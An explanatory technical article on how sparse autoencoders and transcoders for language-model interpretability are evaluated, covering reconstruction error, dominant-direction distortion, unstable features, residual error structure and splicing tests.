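# Evaluating sparse autoencoder reconstructions against the original model's own components

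## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it stands in for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers called activation vectors. The SAE takes one of these vectors and approximately rebuilds it as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary learned in training. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. An SAE's hidden units, called features, often activate for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical construction, so researchers study them instead of the language model's own units.

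*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) calls a separately trained network that imitates part of a language model a proxy module. The part it imitates, usually a single layer, is the original component.

### The layer under study

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward layer), which processes each token separately. Both layers add their output to a running total, with one vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. A layer reads from it by taking a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector. What an early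 layer writes therefore stays available to all later layers unless another layer cancels it.

An MLP layer has a hidden layer of its own, typically four times as wide as the residual stream. If $x$ is the layer's input for one token, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i} a_i(x)\,v_i+b,\qquad a_i(x)=\phi(k_i\cdot x+c_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one term of this sum: an activation $a_i(x)$, which depends on the input, and an output vector $v_i$, which does not. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the formula as a memory lookup. The vector $k_i$ is a key that matches certain inputs, and $v_i$ is the value that a match retrieves. In their illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value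 favours "while" as the next word. A single lookup retrieves a great many values at once, however. In the 16-layer model they examined, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer.

In a gated layer, each neuron's activation is the product of two linear functions of $x$, one of which first goes through a nonlinearity, but the sum over neurons keeps the same form. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed this design, and PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

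It makes sense to speak of neurons only in the hidden layer, where $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The MLP layer's output is a vector in the residual stream, so its coordinates are not neurons either. The distinction matters because, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, earlier work compared learned features with MLP outputs when it should have compared them with the hidden activations.

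### Why researchers looked past the neurons

The memory reading suggests labelling the neurons one at a time. Geva's team tried this on 160 keys, asking graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 texts that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key, but they found 3.6 on average, and a neuron with several patterns is hard to label. Some neurons are much harder to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic, and knowing that it is active gives fairly little information about what the model is computing.

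The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows superposition in small networks, including one with only two dimensions for five properties. When the properties were present most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because the presence of one property looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. Rare properties seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. In such a network, each property has its own direction,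 spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many properties.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons become polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give an example without it. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token after four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct continuation. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network predicts that one perfectly and guesses among three otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If it fires for two kinds, the network always guesses between two, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. They think this is why their attempts to build language models with cleaner neurons failed, and they turned to decomposing an ordinary model after training.

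Arora and colleagues dispute the belief that neurons are poor units for tracing a model's computations, and Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should at least have tried neurons first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes an activation for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' vectors in those proportions. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*,

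$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector to rebuild, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $d_j$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of feature $j$. An SAE usually has many more features than $x$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4. Other SAEs rebuild the outputs of attention or MLP layers.

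With so many features, an SAE could easily copy $x$ without revealing anything useful, so it is required to keep only a few features active at a time. If the model stores many rare properties along overlapping directions, a large dictionary with few active entries might find those directions one by one. Many papers use "feature" for both the properties in the model and the units of the SAE, which assumes that the SAE has found those properties. Reserving the word for the SAE's hidden units is safer.

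The standard measure of sparsity is $L_0$, the number of active features per token, averaged over a body of text. Researchers have several ways to keep it low. The original one adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x).$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second is an L1 penalty on the activations, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it penalizes the size of activations as well as their number, so the activations come out too small. Halving the encoder's weights and doubling the decoder's would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken's team fixed every decoder direction at length one.

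Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the person training the SAE chooses $L_0$ directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Their penalty counts active features regardless of how strongly each one activates. All three designs are in use. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) note plain ReLU in proxies for GPT-2, JumpReLU in Gemma Scope and TopK in Llama Scope. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public collections of SAEs for Google's and Meta's open models, respectively. Under any of these rules, a lower $L_0$ generally means a worse reconstruction for a given dictionary size.

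### Transcoders, and their likeness to the original layer

An SAE outputs an approximation of its input. SAEs can therefore describe the activations before and after an MLP layer, but not the computation in between, which involves thousands of nonlinear neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this is a problem. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer helps to activate some feature after it, but it would not show whether English surnames would do the same in another sentence.

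Their remedy is the transcoder. It has the same equations as an SAE, but it reads the MLP layer's input and its training target is the MLP layer's output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x)=\sum_j z_j(x)\,d_j+b_{\mathrm{dec}}\approx\mathrm{MLP}(x),\qquad z_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The nonlinear step now happens inside the features. The direct effect of feature $j$ on feature $m$ in a later transcoder is $z_j(x)$ times the fixed number $d_j\cdot e_m$. Researchers can compute that number from the weights without running the model.

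A per-layer transcoder, like the one above, imitates one MLP layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The reconstruction of each MLP layer's output is therefore a sum of contributions from features at that layer and all earlier layers. Replacing the MLP outputs with these reconstructions gives what they call a replacement model.

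| | Reads | Produces | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | The residual stream at its own layer | A vector that the model adds to the stream | Neurons |
| SAE | One activation vector | An approximation of the same vector | Features |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | An approximation of that layer's output | Features |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | Approximations of all the MLP outputs | Features, each tied to the layer it reads |

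A transcoder has the same formula as the MLP layer it imitates. Both compute an activation for each hidden unit from the input, then add up fixed vectors weighted by those activations. They differ in how their weights were trained (the MLP layer's for next-token prediction, the transcoder's to imitate that layer), how many hidden units they have and how many of those are active at once. Ye and colleagues adjust the last of these by applying the TopK rule to the original layer, keeping its $k$ most active neurons on each token and setting the others to zero, which yields a version of the layer with any chosen $L_0$. Researchers can therefore measure nearly anything on the neurons that they measure on a transcoder's features, which makes the original layer the natural thing to compare a transcoder with.

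An SAE corresponds less closely to a component of the original model. It approximates the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as Ladner and Althoff's equations show. SAE features are still an alternative to neurons, because both offer a way to split an activation vector into parts, but no layer of the model does what the SAE does.

### What "stands in for" can mean

An explanation that researchers get by studying a proxy is first an explanation of the proxy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology: findings in a mouse apply to a patient only if the mouse is like the patient in the relevant way. A proxy can be like the original component in at least three relevant ways. It may reproduce the component's activations, the language model may make the same predictions when the proxy's output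 replaces the component's, or the proxy may compute its output in the same way.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A reconstruction can be close on average but miss something small that later layers depend on heavily, which changes the predictions. Scores such as explained variance would not reveal this, because they compare only the vectors. A large error can also leave the predictions unchanged if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Neither close activations nor unchanged predictions show that the computation is the same. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates this with sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps.

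In a note he presents as preliminary, Olah distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation. An SAE models a representation, and its features are one way to describe what an activation vector contains. He thinks many flaws in such a description are tolerable, because it may be clumsy for understanding what the model does next but will not mislead. A transcoder models a computation. It can have clean features and a small error on ordinary text yet work differently from the layer it imitates, in which case their outputs may differ on unusual inputs. Olah thinks the scope for such differences is limited because a transcoder must produce the right output after every layer, though toy models show that they can occur. The scope seems greater for a cross-layer transcoder, because one early feature can directly supply what the original builds up over several layers. The tolerance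 for flaws in SAEs covers only statements about what a layer contains. Researchers who link SAE features across layers to explain how the model reached an answer are also making a claim about computation.

The literature uses "faithfulness" in several senses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mean a small reconstruction error. Dunefsky and colleagues use the word both for the error term in the transcoder's training loss and for the change in the language model's loss when the transcoder replaces the layer. Ladner and Althoff require the outputs to stay close for every input in a specified neighbourhood. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the word for the accuracy with which an explanation represents a model's true reasoning process. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness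 (same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness (same internal steps).

From here on, "reconstruction" refers to the activations, "behaviour" refers to the language model's predictions, and "mechanistic faithfulness" means that the proxy computes its output in the same way as the original component. "Circuit faithfulness" is a separate notion that applies to both neurons and features. Arora and colleagues use it to mean how much of a behaviour remains when they fix every unit outside a chosen set at its average value.

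## Measuring reconstruction on the activations

The cheapest test of an SAE takes place entirely on recorded activations. A researcher runs some text through the language model, records the activation vectors at one layer, passes each through the SAE and measures how far the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ lands from the original $x$. The usual distance is the mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2,$$

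where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens.

A raw MSE is hard to interpret, because activation vectors are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of the laziest possible guess, which is to predict the mean activation $\bar{x}$ for every token:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},\qquad \text{explained variance}=1-\mathrm{FVU}.$$

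FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. An explained variance of 1 (an FVU of 0) means the reconstruction is exact on every token. An explained variance of 0 (an FVU of 1) means the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean. Explained variance can also be negative, because a bad reconstruction can lie farther from $x$ than the mean does. Copying $x$ gives a perfect score without any SAE, and *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses that copy as the reference point for its reconstruction scores. The paper also reports the cosine between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which ignores length. For example, a reconstruction that points in exactly the right direction but is 10% too short has a perfect cosine and a squared error of 1% of $\lVert x\rVert^2$.

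Lowering $L_0$ usually reduces accuracy, so papers train several SAEs at different sparsity levels and plot the score against $L_0$. One design is better than another if it has lower error at every $L_0$, which a single pair of numbers cannot establish. Gemma Scope 2, Google's 2025 collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, gives a sense of current values. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured some of its SAEs on Wikipedia text. At a middle layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with about 16,000 features had an FVU of 16.6% with 21 features active per token and 12.4% with 61 active. With about 64,000 features, the figures were 15.4% and 11.3%. In these SAEs, roughly tripling the number of active features reduced FVU more than quadrupling the dictionary size.

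### How the score weights directions

Explained variance combines errors in hundreds or thousands of directions into one number, and they do not count equally. Take any set of perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ that spans the activation space. By Pythagoras, the squared error is the sum of the squared errors along each $u_i$, and the variance splits up in the same way. Let $w_i$ be the share of the total variance that lies along $u_i$, and let $\mathrm{FVU}_i$ be the FVU computed along $u_i$ alone. Then

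$$\mathrm{FVU}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{FVU}_i .$$

So each direction contributes to the reconstruction error in proportion to its variance. If one direction has a thousand times the variance of another, missing 1% of the first direction's variance adds ten times as much error as missing the second direction entirely.

The natural choice of directions is the principal components. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most. Delisle and Tan keep PC1 separate and pool all the others under the name "content", which gives

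$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but leaves 15% of the remaining variance unexplained. The total FVU is $0.97\times 0+0.03\times 0.15=0.0045$, so the reported explained variance is 99.55%. If the SAE left 30% of the remaining variance unexplained, the score would still be 99.1%. An SAE that explained all of the remaining variance but none of PC1 would score 3%.

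When the error along PC1 is negligible, the content error is larger than the reported error by a factor of $1/(1-w_1)$, or about 33 in this example. A gap this large matters in practice only if some real models have variance this concentrated along PC1.

### The dominant direction in real models

In the middle layers of many transformers, a few tokens, often including the first in the text, have very large activation values in a few coordinates. Earlier work named these values massive activations and linked them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A handful of activation vectors much longer than the rest can cause nearly all the variance to lie along one direction.

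Delisle and Tan examined ten models from five families, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after the middle block, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The SAEs had four times as many features as the stream has dimensions, with 64 features active per token. They repeated the training from different random starting points. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

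GPT-2's results are close to the worked example. Its PC1 share was 96.9%, and its SAEs explained 99.56% of the total variance but left 14.1% of the content variance unexplained. The gap was largest for Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, so the content error was about 890 times the reported error. Across the models, the predicted factor $1/(1-w_1)$ matched the measured factor to within 0.2%.

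Rebuilding PC1 matters because the language model depends on it. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 coordinate at its average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But this coordinate holds little information about the text. They trained simple classifiers on Qwen's activations for four tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. Average accuracy was 86.2% with the full activation, 86.3% with PC1 removed and 38.7% with PC1 alone. Researchers who use SAEs to find out what a model represents about its input are mostly interested in the other directions, where the SAE is much less accurate than its score suggests.

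Delisle and Tan compared the SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token. The SAE did better in both models. In GPT-2, PCA left 36% of the content variance unexplained, while the SAE left 14%. The gap was narrower in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PCA left 47% unexplained and the SAE left 32%.

The size of the distortion depends on the layer and on which tokens the researcher counts. In the last block of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance. Dropping the first token of each text cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Public SAE collections handle the large vectors in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare. The figures below are Delisle and Tan's.

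| SAE | Active features per token | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 21 | 0.166 | 0.362 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| Qwen Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 7, all tokens | 50 | 1.021 | 178 |
| The same, without the longest 0.8% of vectors | 50 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| Qwen Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 18, all tokens | 50 | 0.225 | 20.8 |
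| The same, without the longest 0.8% of vectors | 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |

The Gemma SAE's reported error is less than half the Llama SAE's, but their errors outside PC1 are nearly equal. The models and dictionary sizes differ, so this comparison does not rank the two collections. The SAEs in Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection, were trained without the longest vectors and reconstruct those vectors poorly. Including them in the evaluation makes the layer 7 SAE look worse than a constant guess and the layer 18 SAE look better than it is on ordinary tokens. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation before encoding it. For one of them, the ratio of content error to total error was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

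The two scores can also rank SAEs differently. In one comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan whitened the activations before training, rescaling them so that their variance was more even across directions. This lowered the content error by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. A researcher choosing by explained variance would have rejected the SAE with the lower content error.

### Unstable features

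The dominant direction also distorts a popular way of choosing features to study, which is to rank them by how much the language model's loss rises when each one is set to zero. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked features were less likely than random ones to reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start, though one would expect the most important features to reappear. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They counted two features as counterparts if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. Four other models gave similar results.

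The cause is that a sparse code can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. A feature that points along $v$ can supply $a\,v$ alone, but so can two tilted features:

$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,\qquad a\,v=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_++d_-).$$

The sideways parts cancel for every $u$ and every angle $\theta$ below 90°. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so when there is room for both features, training doesn't favor one solution over another. Each training run settles on its own set of tilted features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Zeroing one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which creates a squared error of $\tfrac14a^2\tan^2\theta$ in a direction unrelated to the original signal. Most of the apparent importance seems to come from this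 error. In the four models for which the researchers highlight this test, removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1 produced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss, so the ranking largely measured how fragile one particular SAE's solution was.

The two tilted features need a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when $\theta=0$, so if this explanation is right, an L1 penalty on the activations should favour features that point along PC1. When GPT-2's TopK SAEs were trained with an added L1 penalty, 95% of the top-50 features reappeared, up from 6%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. SAEs with a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty, the oldest design, did not have the problem in any model tested.

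Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, content error fell by 34%, and the increase in the model's loss from inserting the reconstruction fell by 44%. Part of the gain comes from freed capacity. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs in three of the models had used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions with a noticeable PC1 component.

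Outside Qwen, reconstruction improved only slightly, by 0.8% to 4.9% of the content error, and some of that gain came from the extra coefficient that carries PC1. The reconstructions still missed between 11% and 28% of the content variance. Across the whole dictionary, features were no more reproducible than before in most models, and the accuracy of classifiers built on 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on average. Automated descriptions of the top features became clearly more accurate in five of eight models, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking of an existing SAE made the top 50 about as reproducible as retraining did, so retraining is not always necessary.

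The remedy also makes total explained variance even less useful as a score. Because the PC1 component is now copied from the original, it is always reconstructed perfectly, and only the content error measures anything the SAE has learned.

### Equal error, different information

Reporting content error would not settle which information an SAE loses, because a given amount of squared error can fall in many places. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, states this as a theorem about linear readouts. A readout is a linear regression that predicts some property of each token, say whether it is part of a French sentence, from the token's activation vector. Deshpande uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the activations of $n$ tokens and $y$ lists the property's value for each, the fitted predictions are

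$$\hat{y}=X\,(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A reconstruction preserves the readout if fitting the regression to $\hat{X}$ gives the same predictions as fitting it to $X$. The proposition is that, for every $\lambda>0$, there are two reconstructions of the same activations with equal squared error and equal $L_0$, each of which preserves some readout better than the other does.

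Two tokens in two dimensions are enough for the proof. Let the activations be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let $\lambda=0.5$. Reconstruction A multiplies the first vector by 1.5, and reconstruction B multiplies the second by 1.5. One property is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, and the other is the reverse.

| | First token | Second token | Squared error | Prediction of the first property on the first token | Prediction of the second property on the second token |
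|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each reconstruction uses one active feature per token and explains 75% of the variance. A distorts the first readout and leaves the second intact, and B does the opposite.

The damage here is mild, but the same arithmetic allows greater damage. For example, a dataset might have a hundred tokens in a hundred dimensions, where each token has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Suppose two SAEs each output zero for one token, a different one for each SAE, and reconstruct the rest perfectly. Both explain about 99% of the variance with the same $L_0$. Each has lost one property completely, because a readout of this kind predicts 0 for a zero vector, but the scores don't show which property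 it lost.

Deshpande also proves that, as long as the vectors are not too long, the squared error limits how much any readout can change, so a small enough error protects every readout. The ambiguity matters when the error is substantial, as it is when 10% to 30% of the content is unexplained.

Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, one with the usual squared error and one with an extra term that penalizes changes in readouts. In all three pairs, the two SAEs' reconstruction errors differed by no more than about 0.3%, but the second SAE distorted readouts 10.6% to 11.4% less. Of thousands of random readouts, 67% to 69% were clearly better preserved by the second SAE and 9% to 10% by the first.

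These results cover one layer of a small model and use readouts that a researcher refits to the reconstruction. A language model's later layers are not refitted in this way. When Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 and tested it on completing sentences with the right name, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs.

### What the remaining error consists of

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant best described how reconstruction error falls as SAEs grow, which implies that some error would remain however many features one added. SAE researchers had at first expected a larger dictionary to remove the error. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain dense structure, such as random noise, that no short list of features can capture. The unexplained part became known as "dark matter".

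In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the error $x-\hat{x}$ has any pattern by trying to predict it from $x$ with a linear regression. Using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they recorded about 247,000 activations, all from tokens after the 200th position in each text, which should exclude most of the massive activations that occur at the start of a text. They fitted the regression on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest.

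If the errors were random noise, the regression would fail. Instead, it explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, depending on the SAE, and between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. Shrinkage could account for some of this, but not all of it. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, and an error that is just a fraction of $x$ is easy to predict from $x$. But if that were the only cause, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as $x$, and its cosine with $x$ was only about 0.5.

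Large and small SAEs also failed on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's error on a token by a constant predicted a large SAE's error on that token fairly well.

The regression divides the error into two parts. Writing $Bx$ for the best linear prediction,

$$x-\hat{x}=\underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{(x-\hat{x}-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

A large linear part suggests that the SAE mostly fails to capture whole regions of activation space, as would happen if it had not yet learned some features. In the middle layers, this part shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given $L_0$. If this trend continues, wider dictionaries will not reduce the error below the nonlinear part. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly with width.

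To test whether the nonlinear part of the error differs in kind from the other part, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These small gaps support the claim that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but not that it contains none. Both parts affected the language model roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise.

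Attempts to remove the nonlinear part have had limited success. Engels's team kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the cause. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part.

Later work has made more progress on the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. Compared with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, these left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that linear error comes largely from limited capacity, since an SAE with a narrower subject has room for features that a general one leaves out. The remaining error was mostly nonlinear, and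 no one has yet fully explained it.

### Information kept and information used

A low error outside the dominant direction means that the few active features together retain most of the variation in the layer's activity, since $\hat{x}$ is computed from them alone. This holds for the text in the test, and the text can matter a great deal. Delisle and Tan scored one public SAE for Pythia-160M on the same kind of text cut into pieces of different lengths. Its FVU was 2.4% with 128-token pieces and 11.9% with 2,049-token pieces. Shorter pieces mean more first tokens and therefore more of the massive activations. The content error changed little, from 19.4% with the shorter pieces to 17.8% with the longer ones.

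An SAE can reconstruct activations well without dividing them into meaningful features. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole passage, and the SAEs explained 93.8% of the variance. Of 1,000 features sampled at random, about 35% responded to a consistent idea and not just to a fixed phrase or punctuation mark, twice the share for an ordinary SAE. In experiments with artificial data, where the true features are known, SAEs can also reconstruct activations well while finding few of those features.

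Variance also does not measure what the language model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 features near one high-variance direction. Scrambling the activations along that direction, except on the first token, hardly changed the model's output. An SAE that Braun's team trained to preserve both the model's predictions and its later activations had two features near that direction.

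Conversely, a change can make a difference to the model while barely affecting explained variance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs throughout Qwen3-1.7B with target $L_0$ values of 80 and 160. On average across layers, the higher target had little effect on explained variance, but the model generally predicted text better when it ran on the reconstructions from the SAEs with that target.

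## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

To find out whether a reconstruction keeps what the language model uses, researchers run the model on it. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
2. Run it again on the same text, up to the layer under study.
3. Replace the activation vector at each token with the SAE's reconstruction. For a transcoder, replace the MLP layer's output with the transcoder's output.
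4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new probabilities with the old ones.

The later layers keep their weights, so they process the reconstruction exactly as they would any other activation. We call the model with the reconstruction in place the spliced model.

### Comparing the predictions

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The simplest score is the increase in this loss from the original model to the spliced one. KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities directly:

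$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens $v$, and $Q$ is the spliced model's. It is zero only if the two are identical. Top-1 agreement is the share of tokens for which both models rank the same next token first.

These scores can disagree sharply. In the invented cases below, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the first is the correct one.

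| Original probabilities | Spliced probabilities | Increase in loss | KL divergence | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0 | 0.64 | No |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | No |

In the top row, the spliced model makes a different mistake from the original, but the loss is the same because the correct token's probability is unchanged. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL divergence for this reason. The average loss can also stay the same when a splice helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Top-1 agreement doesn't reflect the large drop in confidence in the middle row, and it counts the negligible change in the bottom row as a failure.

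KL divergence captures all of these changes, but it may count too much. A commenter on Gurnee's post doubted that an SAE should have to reproduce every shift among wrong tokens, some of which may be noise. The increase in loss instead measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the correct next token, which is what it was trained to do.

Within one family of SAEs, these scores tend to follow reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence and the increase in loss both followed a power law in the squared error as they enlarged TopK SAEs at a fixed $L_0$. This relation no longer held when they changed $k$ after training. It can also fail when comparing different kinds of proxy. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a layer's own most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, gave a lower KL divergence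 than transcoders despite a much higher FVU.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

An increase in loss of 0.3 is hard to judge on its own. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from removing the activation altogether, which is called ablation:

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{spliced}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the splice did no harm on average, and 0 means it did as much harm as the ablation. Researchers usually ablate by setting the activation to zero, but they can also set it to its average value.

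The choice of baseline can affect the score more than the quality of the SAE does. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.3, and zero ablation gives a loss of 12. The score is $1-0.3/9$, or about 97%. If mean ablation gives a loss of 5, the same SAE scores $1-0.3/2$, or 85%. The SAE would have to cut the increase in loss from 0.3 to under 0.07 to reach 97% against mean ablation.

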